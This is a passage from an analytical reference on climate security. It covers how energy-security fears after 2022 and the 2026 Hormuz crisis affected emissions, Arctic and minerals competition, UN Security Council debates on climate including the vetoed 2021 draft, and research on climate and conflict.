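These gains came mostly from human rights law and humanitarian diplomacy, which do not depend on the claim that migrants endanger the countries they go to. Security was part of the bargain in Australia's treaty with Tuvalu, a group of low-lying Pacific islands with about 11,000 people. Under the treaty, which took effect in 2024, up to 280 Tuvaluans a year can move to Australia, and most of the population entered the first ballot. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before it makes a security arrangement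 with any other country, a condition that reflected Australian ministers' worry about China. That worry led to real protection for Tuvaluans, although moving everyone at this rate would take about 40 years. The treaty did not commit Australia to burn or export less coal.

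## Resource competition and energy supply

Australia's treaty with Tuvalu gave it a say over a place it feared losing to China. Governments have much the same fear of losing access to fuel, metals and shipping routes, and they usually act on it quickly. Emissions fall as a result mainly if the cheapest secure source is a clean one.

The oil crises of the 1970s pushed France towards low-carbon energy and South Africa towards high-carbon energy, though neither government was thinking about the climate. France had little oil or gas of its own, and after Arab producers cut exports in 1973, its government ordered dozens of nuclear reactors, which generated about three quarters of French electricity by 1990. South Africa had plenty of coal, and fewer and fewer countries would sell it oil because of apartheid, so it built two plants at Secunda to turn coal into petrol and diesel. The site is still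 one of the largest single sources of carbon dioxide in the world.

### The Arctic

Late-summer Arctic sea ice covers over a third less area than it did in the early 1980s. Hill points out that this makes it easier to mine, fish and drill in the Arctic. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, cites an American government estimate that the region may hold 13% of the world's undiscovered oil and 30% of its undiscovered gas. It also reports that in 2025 a container service from Ningbo in China reached Felixstowe in England in about 20 days, close to half the time the trip takes through Suez.

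These opportunities are smaller than they sound. The resource estimate dates from 2008, and most of the oil and gas probably lies in waters where one coastal state already has the rights. Getting it out is also expensive, and Shell gave up looking for oil off Alaska in 2015 after spending about $7 billion. The route along Russia's coast carried about 38 million tonnes in 2024, compared with more than a billion through Suez in a normal year, and most of that was Russia's own fuel and other cargo, not trade between Asia and Europe. Global Times contrasts a ship leaving Busan for the Arctic in August 2026 with the attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, but a ship from Busan to Europe does not pass through Hormuz, and Gulf oil cannot leave by way of the Arctic.

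Governments have still spent heavily. In February 2026 the US Coast Guard finished awarding contracts for 11 icebreakers, with the first due in early 2028. In March Canada announced C$32 billion for its northern bases, some of which may overlap with the NORAD spending announced earlier. In August it announced more than C$11 billion for six icebreakers. Russia, which has by far the largest icebreaker fleet, is working on an Arctic transport plan that runs to 2050.

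Icebreaker purchases are weak evidence that warming drives the competition, because countries buy icebreakers to get through the ice that remains. Less ice does bring more ships, some of which will need rescuing. But the United States needed new icebreakers mainly because it had neglected its old ones, and its only heavy icebreaker entered service in 1976. Congress funded the new ships in the same July 2025 law that expanded border enforcement.

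Donald Trump's claim to Greenland has even less to do with climate change, because the reasons for it would hold even if the ice had never melted. He first proposed buying the island from Denmark in 2019 and revived the idea in 2025. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had opposed him, then dropped the threat within days after talks with NATO's secretary general. His stated reasons were missile defense and Russian and Chinese activity nearby. Harry Truman's government offered Denmark $100 million for the island in 1946, and the United States has had an air base in Greenland's far north since the early 1950s, because the shortest path for a bomber or missile between Russia and America crosses the Arctic.

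Russia's invasion of Ukraine also divided the region more than the melting ice did. It ended most cooperation between Russia and its neighbors and brought Finland and Sweden into NATO, so every Arctic state except Russia is now a member. Warming probably explains a good part of the commercial interest in the Arctic but only a little of the military spending. Global Times gives warming a larger role, but the newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and has some reason to prefer an account that attributes the alarm to warming rather than to China or Russia.

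None of this spending reduces emissions, and any extra oil and gas would add to them. But critics can't blame much of this on the security framing, because the United States competed most aggressively after it had stopped talking about climate security.

Rivers are a similar case. Hill writes that climate change is already worsening tensions along the Indus, which India and Pakistan share. The glaciers that feed the river are shrinking, and the 1960 treaty governing it did not account for this. But India suspended the treaty in April 2025 because it blamed Pakistan for an attack in which gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. Climate change did not cause that dispute, though it made the water more valuable as a weapon.

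### Critical minerals

Solar panels, batteries and electric motors need lithium, graphite, rare earths and other minerals, and so do jet engines and computer chips. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that the International Energy Agency (IEA) considers strategic for energy, with an average market share of 70%, according to Down To Earth's *IEA warns of mounting security risks in ‘Age of Electricity’* (2025). More than half of the 20 are subject to trade restrictions.

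Importers also have a reason to worry about depending on foreign suppliers for clean energy. The United States and the EU both raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024, partly to protect their own carmakers and partly out of fear of dependence. Tariffs make the cars more expensive, so the same worry that favors wind farms over Russian gas can also slow purchases of clean energy equipment.

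Depending on imported gas is more dangerous than depending on imported solar panels. A country that loses its gas supply has a crisis within weeks. If it loses its supply of solar panels, the ones already on its roofs keep working for decades, and it has time to find another seller or build a factory. Maria Pastukhova of the think tank E3G made this argument about Europe in a 2022 interview with Carbon Brief. She expected Europe to stay dependent on China for raw materials but thought European industry would no longer be vulnerable to a single gas supplier.

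### Europe's plan after the invasion of Ukraine

In 2021 Russia supplied 39% of the EU's gas and a quarter of its oil. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Commission published the *REPowerEU Plan* (2022) to end these imports well before 2030.

The Commission already had a climate package to build on. "Fit for 55", which it had proposed in July 2021, was meant to cut net emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030. REPowerEU raised several of the package's targets:

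- Renewables would supply 45% of energy in 2030 instead of 40%. This meant 1,236 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity instead of 1,067.
- Energy use would be 13% below earlier projections instead of 9%.
- Solar capacity would double by 2025 and reach almost 600 GW by 2030, and some new buildings would have to have panels on the roof.
- Governments would mark out areas where wind and solar projects could get permits faster. A wind farm could take up to nine years to get one.

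The Commission did not raise the 55% target itself. It wanted to end reliance on Russian gas and thought it could do so while keeping the existing climate target. A government that had come to see warming as the threat would have raised the target first.

*Implementing the REPower EU Action Plan* (European Commission staff, 2022) lists ways the EU could do without Russian gas. Fit for 55 would already save 116 billion cubic meters (bcm) a year by 2030. The table shows where another 194 bcm would come from.

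| Replacement for Russian gas, beyond Fit for 55 | Billion cubic meters a year by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Gas from other countries | 60 |
| Energy efficiency and heat pumps | 37 |
| Hydrogen made with renewable power | 27 |
| Running coal plants longer and harder | 24 |
| Biomethane and biomass | 18 |
| Changes in industry | 12 |
| Households and services switching fuel because of prices | 9 |
| Keeping nuclear plants open | 7 |

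Just over half of the replacement for Russian gas was low-carbon. Buying gas from Qatar or America instead of Russia does little or nothing for the climate, and burning coal instead of gas roughly doubles the emissions from each unit of electricity. So about two fifths of the replacement came from measures that did little or nothing for the climate or harmed it, although von der Leyen, the Commission's president, described the plan as speed-charging the EU's climate program.

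Gabbatiss (2022), in *How the EU plans to end its reliance on Russian fossil fuels*, found that the Commission's figures put gas use in 2030 under the EU's plan at 48% below the level implied by Fit for 55, and coal use at 41% above it. The text of the Commission's staff paper suggests a smaller gap for coal, but it measures the two scenarios from different years. Of the €300 billion in extra investment needed by 2030, about €10 billion was for gas terminals and pipelines and up to €2 billion was for oil, together around 4% of the total. This excludes the cost of buying the coal.

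A security plan can work against an existing climate policy, as happened with the EU carbon market. Large emitters in the EU must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit, and the Commission wanted to raise €20 billion by selling extra allowances from a reserve. Agence Europe reported that E3G and Ville Niinistö, a Green member of the European Parliament, thought this could increase emissions. Peter Liese, who led the Parliament's work on the carbon market, thought it would calm prices without endangering the target. In the final deal, most of the money came from allowances that were due to be sold later anyway, which largely answered the objection.

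The staff estimated that all this extra investment was equal to about 5% of the total the EU had already planned for Fit for 55. They also estimated that higher prices alone would account for about 40 bcm of the further fall in gas use, and the new measures for almost 100 bcm.

### What Europe did

The final laws of 2023 set binding targets of 42.5% for renewables and 11.7% for energy savings, both above the proposals from before the war but below those the Commission made after it began.

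Solar power did best. The Commission's target for 2025 equals about 400 GW measured by the panels' rated output, as the industry does, and the EU slightly exceeded it by the end of that year. In December 2021, before the invasion, the trade body SolarPower Europe had expected about 330 GW by the end of 2025. The extra 75 GW or so generates roughly 75 terawatt-hours a year in Europe's climate. This avoids about 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1% of the EU's emissions, if it replaces gas power, and a little over 2% if it replaces coal.

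That's a useful amount, and more than any other route in this reference has produced so far, but not all of it is due to fear of Russia. Solar panel prices roughly halved in 2023 because Chinese factories were making too many. Wind power grew more slowly than the plan needed, and renewable hydrogen, which was supposed to replace 27 bcm of gas, has barely started. In 2024, the EU's own auditors called the hydrogen targets too ambitious.

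EU gas use fell by about a fifth between 2021 and 2023, far ahead of the 30% fall that Fit for 55 had expected over the whole decade. But some of the drop came from mild winters, and some from fertilizer and chemical plants that cut production because they couldn't afford the gas. If factories elsewhere then made those goods, the emissions moved there too. Gas use has not fallen much since 2023.

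The return to coal was short. Coal-fired generation in the EU rose by about 7% in 2022 and fell by about a quarter in 2023, and in 2024 the EU got more electricity from solar than from coal. The Commission's forecast of much higher coal use in 2030 now looks too pessimistic. Sarah Brown of the think tank Ember was right when she told Gabbatiss that a temporary increase didn't worry her because coal was so expensive. Net emissions fell by about 8% in 2023, the largest drop in decades outside the pandemic.

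The gas terminals will last longer. Between 2022 and 2024 the EU added about 70 bcm a year of capacity to import liquefied natural gas, but in 2024 it used less than half of its total capacity. By 2025 the United States supplied more than half of the EU's liquefied gas. European countries had turned to American gas to be safe from Russia, but in January 2026 Trump threatened them over Greenland. In hindsight, fewer terminals and more heat pumps would have been better, though in the summer of 2022 nobody could know that the coming winter would be mild.

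High prices also made other climate measures harder to pass. The column *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (Bousso, 2025) argues that the climate agenda slowed after the 2022 price shock. For example, EU governments agreed in late 2025 to delay the bloc's new carbon market for road and heating fuels by a year. Voters who have just had two winters of very high bills may like the idea of a wind farm but will not want a new charge on heating.

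### The Hormuz disruption of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and from March ships could no longer pass reliably through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day and nearly a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (News, 2026). This was a much larger test than the one in 2022, and it affected many countries that were poorer than those in Europe and had weaker climate policies.

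Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said in New York in September that the world would invest $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in fossil fuels. The figures are right, but the war can't have affected them much. Bousso gave the same $2.2 trillion for 2025, before the war started, and most projects spending money this year were approved earlier. The IEA's definition of clean energy is also broad and includes power grids.

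The changes within the total are more informative, though mixed. According to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026), grid spending will rise by nearly 20%, while oil spending will fall for the third year in a row despite the higher oil price. Renewable power will get about $665 billion, but its growth has slowed. Gas investment will be the highest in a decade, and coal investment, at $180 billion, will be the highest since 2012. China accounts for almost 70% of spending on coal supply.

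The IEA had expected coal use to fall slightly in 2026 but now forecasts a 1.2% rise to a record 8.94 billion tonnes (IEA, *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict*, 2026). Hardly any coal passes through Hormuz, but the loss of liquefied gas shipments made gas expensive, so power companies in Europe, Japan, Korea and elsewhere burned more coal. Chinese firms also used more coal to make chemicals because oil was expensive.

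In Carbon Brief's *Global fossil-fuel emissions set to fall in 2026 amid Hormuz crisis*, Evans (2026) argues that much of the increase is unrelated to the war. The strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, raised demand for air conditioning and left less water for hydropower, and China wasted more of its wind and solar power. He adds that few countries have enough idle coal plants to switch to coal on a large scale.

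Emissions probably still fell. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, 2026) projects a drop of 0.4%, with oil down 1.9%, gas down 0.3% and coal up 0.6%. The range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Before the war, analysts had expected a slight rise, according to *The Iran War Unexpectedly Drove Down Carbon Emissions This Year* (Plumer, 2026).

The changes in the IEA's forecasts over the year give a rough estimate of the shock's effect, although they also reflect other surprises such as El Niño. Evans reports that the forecast for oil demand went from a rise of 930,000 barrels a day to a fall of 2.5 million, a swing of about 3.3%. The forecast for gas went from a rise of 2% to a fall of 0.6%. Oil causes about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, gas about 8 billion and coal about 16 billion. The revisions therefore lowered expected emissions by about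 0.4 billion tonnes for oil and 0.2 billion for gas, and raised them by about 0.2 billion for coal. Coal offset at most about a third of the reduction from oil and gas, and the net reduction was around 1% of the world's fossil emissions.

Some of that 1% comes from mitigation that will last. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that China's oil emissions will fall by 4.6%, and Plumer notes that China has nearly as many electric cars as the rest of the world combined. Another part comes from hardship. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) describes how Bangladesh and Pakistan could not afford liquefied gas and had to ration energy. Rationing cuts emissions, but nobody would choose it as a climate policy, and people will use more power as soon as they can. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the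 scientists behind the carbon projections, expects emissions to rebound when the oil tensions end, as they did after the financial crisis and the pandemic.

### Why the fuel at home matters

Laura Cozzi of the IEA told the Associated Press that governments' responses to an energy crisis were, for the first time, "very strongly aligned" with what the energy transition needs (Hindustan Times, *Iran war energy shock to permanently reshape global energy sector, says IEA*). IntelliNews' *Iran war switches energy investment priorities from climate to security* (2026) is based on the same agency's work but reports that governments have downgraded green goals.

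Both views can be right, because priorities can change while purchases stay much the same. Fuel importers have good reason to buy solar panels even if they no longer care about the climate. Clean energy and efficiency saved the five largest fuel-importing regions about $260 billion on imports in 2025, according to Down To Earth (2026). The difference between the two views appears where coal is the cheap, secure fuel.

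India's government wants the country to be energy independent by 2047, and it has both coal and sun to draw on. The IEA expects renewables and nuclear power to grow from 28% of India's electricity in 2025 to 51% in 2035, but the country's emissions are also set to rise by 4.4% in 2026. Hindustan Times' *IEA warns of lasting Hormuz shock, hails India’s clean push* (2026) reports that in the IEA's more ambitious scenario for India, the country imports less oil partly by using more electric cars and partly by using more of its own coal for power. For the rest of Asia, the agency warns that security concerns "could encourage governments to rely on coal for longer".

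The IEA's projections of warming have barely changed. Its November 2026 outlook projects between 2.5°C and 2.9°C under existing or announced policies, and a year earlier its figure for existing policies was also 2.9°C. The agency's director calls the disruption the largest energy security crisis ever and sees no way back to the old energy system. But in the scenario where Hormuz stays dangerous, new pipelines and other producers make up for much of the oil that no longer passes through the strait, and burning that oil causes the same warming.

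### When the threat is a supplier

Europe after 2022 is still the best evidence that a security argument can bring mitigation, and it fits the strict definition of securitization better than most climate policy does. In December 2022, EU ministers sped up permits for wind, solar and heat pumps under an emergency clause in the EU treaties that let them act without the European Parliament. McDonald looked for emergency measures that cut emissions and found none taken against warming, but this one was taken for energy security. The public largely agreed with the reasoning behind it. In a Commission poll in spring 2022, 84% of Europeans said Russia's invasion of Ukraine made investing in renewables more urgent. This fits the survey experiments in which energy independence did better than other security arguments.

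But ministers named Russia as the threat. Their energy security argument would have worked even if warming were harmless or not happening, whereas the people who had spent two decades calling climate change a security threat were arguing that warming itself was dangerous. In *What climate security means now* (2026), Miliband, who was Britain's climate secretary in 2008, says that people now see the case for clean energy as energy security because of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. He asks them to "take the next step" and recognize climate change as a national security issue.

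A tonne of carbon dioxide avoided out of fear of Vladimir Putin is as good for the climate as any other, and by Trombetta's test, which asks whether policies followed, the EU's measures are a success for somebody. But the motive affects what happens next. A government that fears a supplier can stop worrying once it finds a friendlier one, or when the war ends. The IEA thinks coal use could fall in 2027 if gas flows through Hormuz again, and oil use would presumably recover for the same reason. Fear of a supplier also gives no reason to protect a forest or make cleaner cement. A rich coal producer like Australia could remove that fear completely without cutting emissions at all.

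Europe's response to the invasion also depended heavily on earlier climate policy. Germany began paying generous prices for solar power in 2000, for environmental reasons, and that demand helped make panels cheap. The Commission had already proposed Fit for 55 when Russia invaded, so it had draft laws it could tighten within weeks. If the invasion had happened in 2002, panels would have cost many times more, and Europe's cheapest secure fuel would probably have been coal. Campaigners who want the next supply crisis to cut emissions would do well to make clean energy cheap and get the permits ready beforehand, which is ordinary climate policy and doesn't need a security argument.

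Energy infrastructure that governments build in a crisis tends to outlast it. France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, most of which it ordered because of an oil embargo that ended in 1974. South Africa's Secunda plant still turns coal into petrol, more than thirty years after the end of apartheid.

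## Climate change in the UN Security Council

Fear of a hostile supplier led governments to act separately to protect their own fuel supplies. Many advocates of climate security wanted governments to agree that warming endangers all of them. The obvious place to seek that agreement was the UN Security Council, the 15-member body that the UN Charter makes responsible for international peace. Its members have debated climate change since 2007, but they have never adopted a resolution on the subject as a whole, and nothing they have agreed requires any government to cut emissions.

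### What the Council could order

The General Assembly, in which every country has a vote, can mostly only make recommendations to governments, but the Security Council can give orders that every UN member has to follow. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council can declare something a threat to the peace, impose sanctions and authorize force. A Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and fails if any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it.

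The Council usually uses these powers to respond to a particular war or government, but it has also used them to make general rules. After the September 2001 attacks it ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime, and in 2004 it ordered them all to help keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A lawyer could argue for a similar order on emissions. Palau's ambassador, Stuart Beck, suggested one in 2008, with mandatory limits for every country and sanctions to encourage compliance. No member of the Council took up the idea. The permanent members produce well over 40% of the world's greenhouse gases, and any one of them could have vetoed it.

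### From 2007 to Lake Chad

Britain called the Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007, and its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired it. She argued that an unstable climate would worsen familiar causes of war. More than 50 countries spoke. China said the Council lacked the expertise to deal with the issue, and Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, accused it of encroaching on the work of bodies in which every country has a seat. Developing countries were divided, however. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said climate change was as serious a danger to them as guns and bombs were to others. The Council issued no resolution or statement after the debate.

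Germany brought climate change back to the Council in July 2011. Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, asked on behalf of the Pacific islands for a UN special representative on climate and security and a study of whether the UN could cope with the consequences of warming. Russia and China resisted even a short text, and the American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the Council's silence pathetic. That evening the members agreed on a presidential statement, which needs the consent of all 15 and is not binding. In it they expressed concern that climate change might "in the long run" aggravate some existing threats to peace, but they did not give the islands a special representative.

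The Council was more willing to mention climate change in texts about particular wars. In March 2017 it unanimously adopted resolution 2349 on the Lake Chad region, where the jihadist group Boko Haram was fighting the armies of Nigeria and its neighbors. In one paragraph, the Council recognizes that climate and ecological changes, among other factors, harm the region's stability, and calls for better risk assessments by governments and the UN. The United States voted for the resolution two months into Donald Trump's first term.

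Later resolutions on Somalia, Mali and other conflicts included similar wording, and the UN mission in Somalia appointed an adviser on environmental security. By 2023 the Council had adopted more than 70 resolutions and statements that touched on the subject, according to *Should the Security Council Engage with Implications of Climate Change?* (Buhaug, de Coning and von Uexkull, 2023). *Climatizing the UN Security Council* (Maertens, 2021) calls it "climatization" when people in other fields of international politics come to see their work in terms of climate change. That word fits these developments better than "securitization", because peacekeepers learned to consider drought but the Council did not use its powers for climate policy.

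### The draft that Russia vetoed

In 2020 Germany prepared a resolution on climate and security in general, but never put it to a vote because the Trump administration, Russia and China opposed it. After Joe Biden took office, Ireland and Niger tried again.

The draft they brought to the UN Security Council (2021) has 17 operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that say what should happen, and none of them obliges a government to do anything. The Secretary-General would have had to report within two years on how climate change affected security in the places already on the Council's agenda, and to make climate risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict prevention. UN missions would have considered climate risk in their analysis, and peacekeepers would have received training on it "within existing resources". Other paragraphs encourage data sharing, mediation and the involvement of women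 and young people.

The sponsors mention mitigation once, in the preamble, where they stress the central place of adaptation and then acknowledge the contribution of "early mitigation action" to preventing conflict. The operative part covers only the UN's own emissions, and only indirectly, through paragraph 13, which has missions manage their environmental impact with the UN's internal climate plan in mind. Peacekeeping missions emit roughly a million tonnes a year, about 0.002% of the world total.

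The Council voted on the draft resolution on 13 December 2021, with twelve members in favor, Russia and India against, and China abstaining. Russia's vote was a veto, while India's did not affect the result because India is not a permanent member. The United Nations press summary, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII, which the draft does not invoke, so a reader could easily think that Russia had blocked a binding order.

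### Survival, mandate and blame

According to the record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), the Irish ambassador described the draft resolution as a response to climate risks in conflicts already on the agenda, "no more, no less". Niger's ambassador said his country lived with the problem every day, and asked why the Council could adopt resolutions on Covid-19, even though the World Health Organization existed, but not one on the climate. Estonia spoke of Pacific islanders who call climate change the gravest threat to their region, and of states whose existence is at risk. Before the meeting, Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, had argued that the subject's complexity was a reason for the Council to act as a focal point where climate scientists and experts on political violence could share what they know.

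Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, had three main objections. He said that blaming the climate drew attention away from the real causes of conflict, including Western interventions and colonial history, and that peacekeepers with brief training could not judge the effects of climate change. He also called the approach a "ticking time bomb" that could put almost any country on the Council's agenda, because the whole world feels those effects. The last objection is weak against the draft itself, since the report was to cover only places already on the agenda. It is stronger as an objection to what the Council might do later. Governments that remembered the intervention in Libya, which the Council authorized in 2011, had reason to consider that possibility.

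India's case was stronger. Its ambassador pointed out that under the UN climate convention every country takes part, decisions need consensus, and the agreed principle is that rich countries carry more of the burden. In the Council, 15 countries decide, several of them among the largest historical emitters. He asked what the resolution could achieve that the convention could not, and suspected it was an attempt to distract from unpaid climate finance. *Climate Change Resolution Fails to Pass UN Security Council* (2022), from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, also finds some of the objections valid, particularly those about representation and coercive intervention.

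China's ambassador said that the most important response was to cut emissions to net zero, and complained that the draft did not address this. He also suggested that the Council set up a mechanism to monitor whether developed countries kept their promises on climate finance. This was partly a debating point, since China would never have accepted similar monitoring of its coal plants. But he was right that the resolution, written by the most vocal supporters of climate action, contained nothing on mitigation.

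Kenya voted for the draft but made perhaps the best criticism of it. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, said that some of the draft's strongest supporters had helped weaken earlier commitments at the Glasgow climate conference a month before. He wondered what they could promise in New York that they could not promise in Glasgow. He wanted future work to cover the countries causing climate change as much as those suffering from it.

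The sponsors stressed that 113 countries supported them. Nebenzia replied that 80 had not signed. India's claim to speak for the developing world was doubtful, because the sponsors included about half the governments of Africa and most small island states. But they did not include Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Egypt, Pakistan or Bangladesh, and Bangladesh has more people exposed to rising seas than all the small islands combined.

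Both sides presented this as a dispute about principle, and for India and Kenya it probably was. Russia's motives are harder to judge because it depends on oil and gas income, but the draft would not have reduced its sales. Security Council Report (2022), from a research group in New York that follows the Council, says Russia had apparently signalled in private that it would veto the draft. The sponsors went ahead anyway, hoping, as the Irish ambassador put it, that the weight of evidence would bring consensus.

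### What research finds about climate and war

The evidence linking climate change to insecurity is real but weaker than "compelling", as Ireland called it. Russia's claim that the link has no scientific basis at all is further from the truth. China's view, that the path from climate change to insecurity is far from clear and depends on the place, is closest to what most researchers think.

Researchers check whether violence was more common in years or places that were unusually hot or dry. In 2013 Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 such studies in the journal *Science*. They estimated that a shift of one standard deviation toward heat or extreme rainfall raised the rate of conflict between groups by 14%. A shift of that size is roughly the difference between an average year and one more extreme than five years in six. In a country with a 3% chance of civil war each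 year, a 14% increase would raise the chance to 3.4%.

Halvard Buhaug of the Peace Research Institute Oslo and 25 colleagues replied that the selection of studies was flawed and that the analysis combined things that do not belong together. They considered the results mixed and inconclusive. Joshua Busby, a political scientist who signed the reply, called the dispute "he said, she said" in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. He worried that researchers had a statistical finding without a theory to explain it, and wanted more work on mechanisms such as food prices.

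For a 2019 study in *Nature*, Katharine Mach and her colleagues interviewed 11 experts from both camps at length. The experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of armed conflicts within countries over the past century, and all of them ranked poverty, weak states and a recent history of war as stronger influences. They estimated a chance of about 13% that climate would substantially raise the risk of conflict with 2°C of warming, and 26% with 4°C. Summaries often report these figures as the risk of war itself, which makes them sound much worse.

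According to a policy brief by Buhaug, de Coning and von Uexkull, the UN's climate science panel similarly concluded that climate hazards contribute to conflict, that the average effect so far is modest, and that it will probably grow. So there is decent support for asking peacekeepers to consider drought, which is what the vetoed draft was about, but little for claiming that cutting emissions would prevent many wars soon.

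**Syria.** In November 2025 Greece's delegate told the Council that the drought of 2006 to 2010 had ruined Syrian farms and driven thousands to the cities, and that this may have added to the tensions before the civil war. Colin Kelley and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in a 2015 paper. They found that human influence had made a drought that severe two to three times as likely, and cited an estimate that up to 1.5 million people had moved.

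Jan Selby and colleagues disputed the argument in 2017. They doubted that the evidence tied the drought to human-caused warming. They found UN estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 displaced families, or some 300,000 people, far fewer than 1.5 million. Many of those families may have left for other reasons, since in 2008 the government had more than tripled the price of diesel, which farmers needed for their pumps. Selby and colleagues also found no good evidence that the migrants started the protests, which spread from the southern city of Daraa after police detained and tortured schoolboys over graffiti.

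Kelley and colleagues report that Syria's cities grew by about 4.9 million people between 2002 and 2010. If 1.5 million came because of the drought, they made up nearly a third of that growth. If 300,000 did, they made up about 6%, and Iraqi refugees were a much larger group. The drought ruined families and may have made the country a little less stable, but the government's response to the protests explains far more about the war. Greece's careful "may have added" is defensible, but many speeches on the subject have been less careful.

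**Lake Chad.** The lake has lost 90% of its area since the 1960s, but almost all of the loss came before the late 1980s, after two decades of poor rains. Since then it has stayed roughly the same size or grown a little. The usual story is that the shrinking left fishermen and farmers with nothing and Boko Haram with recruits, but the group's uprising didn't begin until July 2009, with attacks on the police in northeastern Nigeria. It came back as a much deadlier insurgency after officers killed its leader in custody. In November 2025, Algeria's representative was still telling the Council about the shrinking of the Lake Chad Basin.

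*Shoring Up Stability*, a 2019 report by Janani Vivekananda and colleagues for the German think tank adelphi, is a better guide. It also finds that Lake Chad is not currently shrinking, and that the climate harms people through heat and unpredictably timed rain. People around the lake used to cope by switching between fishing, farming and herding as the water rose and fell. The war stopped them, partly because armies closed off islands and banned trades that might fund the insurgents. Here the conflict made people more vulnerable to the climate at least as much as the climate made them more vulnerable to conflict. Resolution 2349, which names climate change "among other factors" affecting the region's stability, is consistent with this research.

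von Uexkull and Buhaug (2025), in *Scientific uptake in United Nations Security Council debates on climate change*, looked at how far Council members used such research between 2007 and 2022. Members increasingly described the risks as real but dependent on context, as researchers do, yet they rarely referred to the science directly, and did so selectively. The two authors think that more engagement with the research might have helped to resolve the disagreements. It is hard to see how. India accepted in 2021 that climate change may have made conflicts in the Sahel worse, and voted against anyway because its objection was about who decides.

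Rising seas could make Tuvalu uninhabitable even without a war, so the island states' case does not depend on research linking climate change to war. But because the Council deals with wars, the sponsors argued mostly about wars, where their evidence was weaker. One paragraph of the preamble covered the danger to the islands themselves.

### After the veto

Shortly after the vote, Krampe and de Coning, writing for SIPRI, predicted that the veto would delay a general resolution by "another year or two". Nearly five years later, the Council has not adopted one, and the prospects are worse.

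Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes China, Russia and the United States as having strong reservations about climate change as a subject for the Council. Britain, France and seven elected members had promised to work it into the Council's business. Together they had the nine votes needed to pass a resolution, provided no permanent member vetoed it. Four of the seven elected members left the Council at the end of 2025.

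The Council held its only formal meeting of 2025 on the subject on 6 November. According to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*, the American representative said that his country wanted the UN to go "back to basics". He said that Trump had left the Paris Agreement because it burdened some countries unfairly while sparing much larger ones, and that one permanent member, plainly China, produced more than 26% of global emissions and was manipulating data. Russia's representative called for discussion at a "professional, rather than propaganda level". China was less hostile than in 2021 and was willing to consider climate's role in conflicts case by case.

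Climate work inside UN missions has continued, though without a dedicated budget (Moe 2024, *From silos to synergies*). *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from the Danish research institute DIIS, reports that eleven missions now include climate change. DIIS considers the Trump administration a bigger obstacle than China. It advises Denmark, then an elected member of the Council, not to pursue a general resolution, and suggests that missions might in some places do better to talk about floods and droughts than about "climate change". American officials seem to have kept some climate work alive in the same way during Trump's first term. Avoiding the term is sensible for a mission in South Sudan, but it also means giving up the hope that calling climate change a security issue would make governments act.

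Supporters have had more success outside the Council. The International Court of Justice, at the General Assembly's request, advised in July 2025 that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly endorsed that opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran were among those voting no. Ada Derana's *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026) reports that the United States had lobbied against the text and that its delegate objected to its "inappropriate political demands relating to fossil fuels".

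| Text | Result | Does it cover countries' emissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Council presidential statement, 2011 | Agreed by all 15 members; not binding | No new measures |
| Council resolution 2349 on Lake Chad, 2017 | Unanimous | No |
| Draft Council resolution, 2021 | Vetoed, 12 votes to 2 | No |
| General Assembly resolution, 2026 | Adopted, 141 votes to 8; not binding | Yes: national plans for 1.5°C and an end to fossil fuel subsidies |

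*Competing Climate Visions Clash at UN General Assembly* (Azhar, 2026) reports that in his September 2026 speech to the Assembly, Trump argued against cutting emissions.

### Sears's theory of failure

The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation on why governments so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity as a whole. Macrosecuritization, which treats humanity as the thing to be protected, requires a body with the authority to act for humanity, and none exists. Sears argues that in practice the great powers therefore decide among themselves.

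Inside each great power, two accounts of danger compete. In one, a weapon, a technology or a changing atmosphere threatens everyone, and governments should restrain it together. In the other, the threat is a rival country, and restraint would only help the rival. Sears names three things that affect which account wins:

- how stable the distribution of power between countries is
- how strong the domestic groups promoting each account are, and what they want
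- what political leaders believe about the threat

In Sears's theory, macrosecuritization fails when the national account wins in the great powers, because they then fear each other more than the shared danger. They can agree if the account about humanity wins. Sears developed the theory from three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and artificial intelligence. The Council's record on climate change therefore tests it on a new case.

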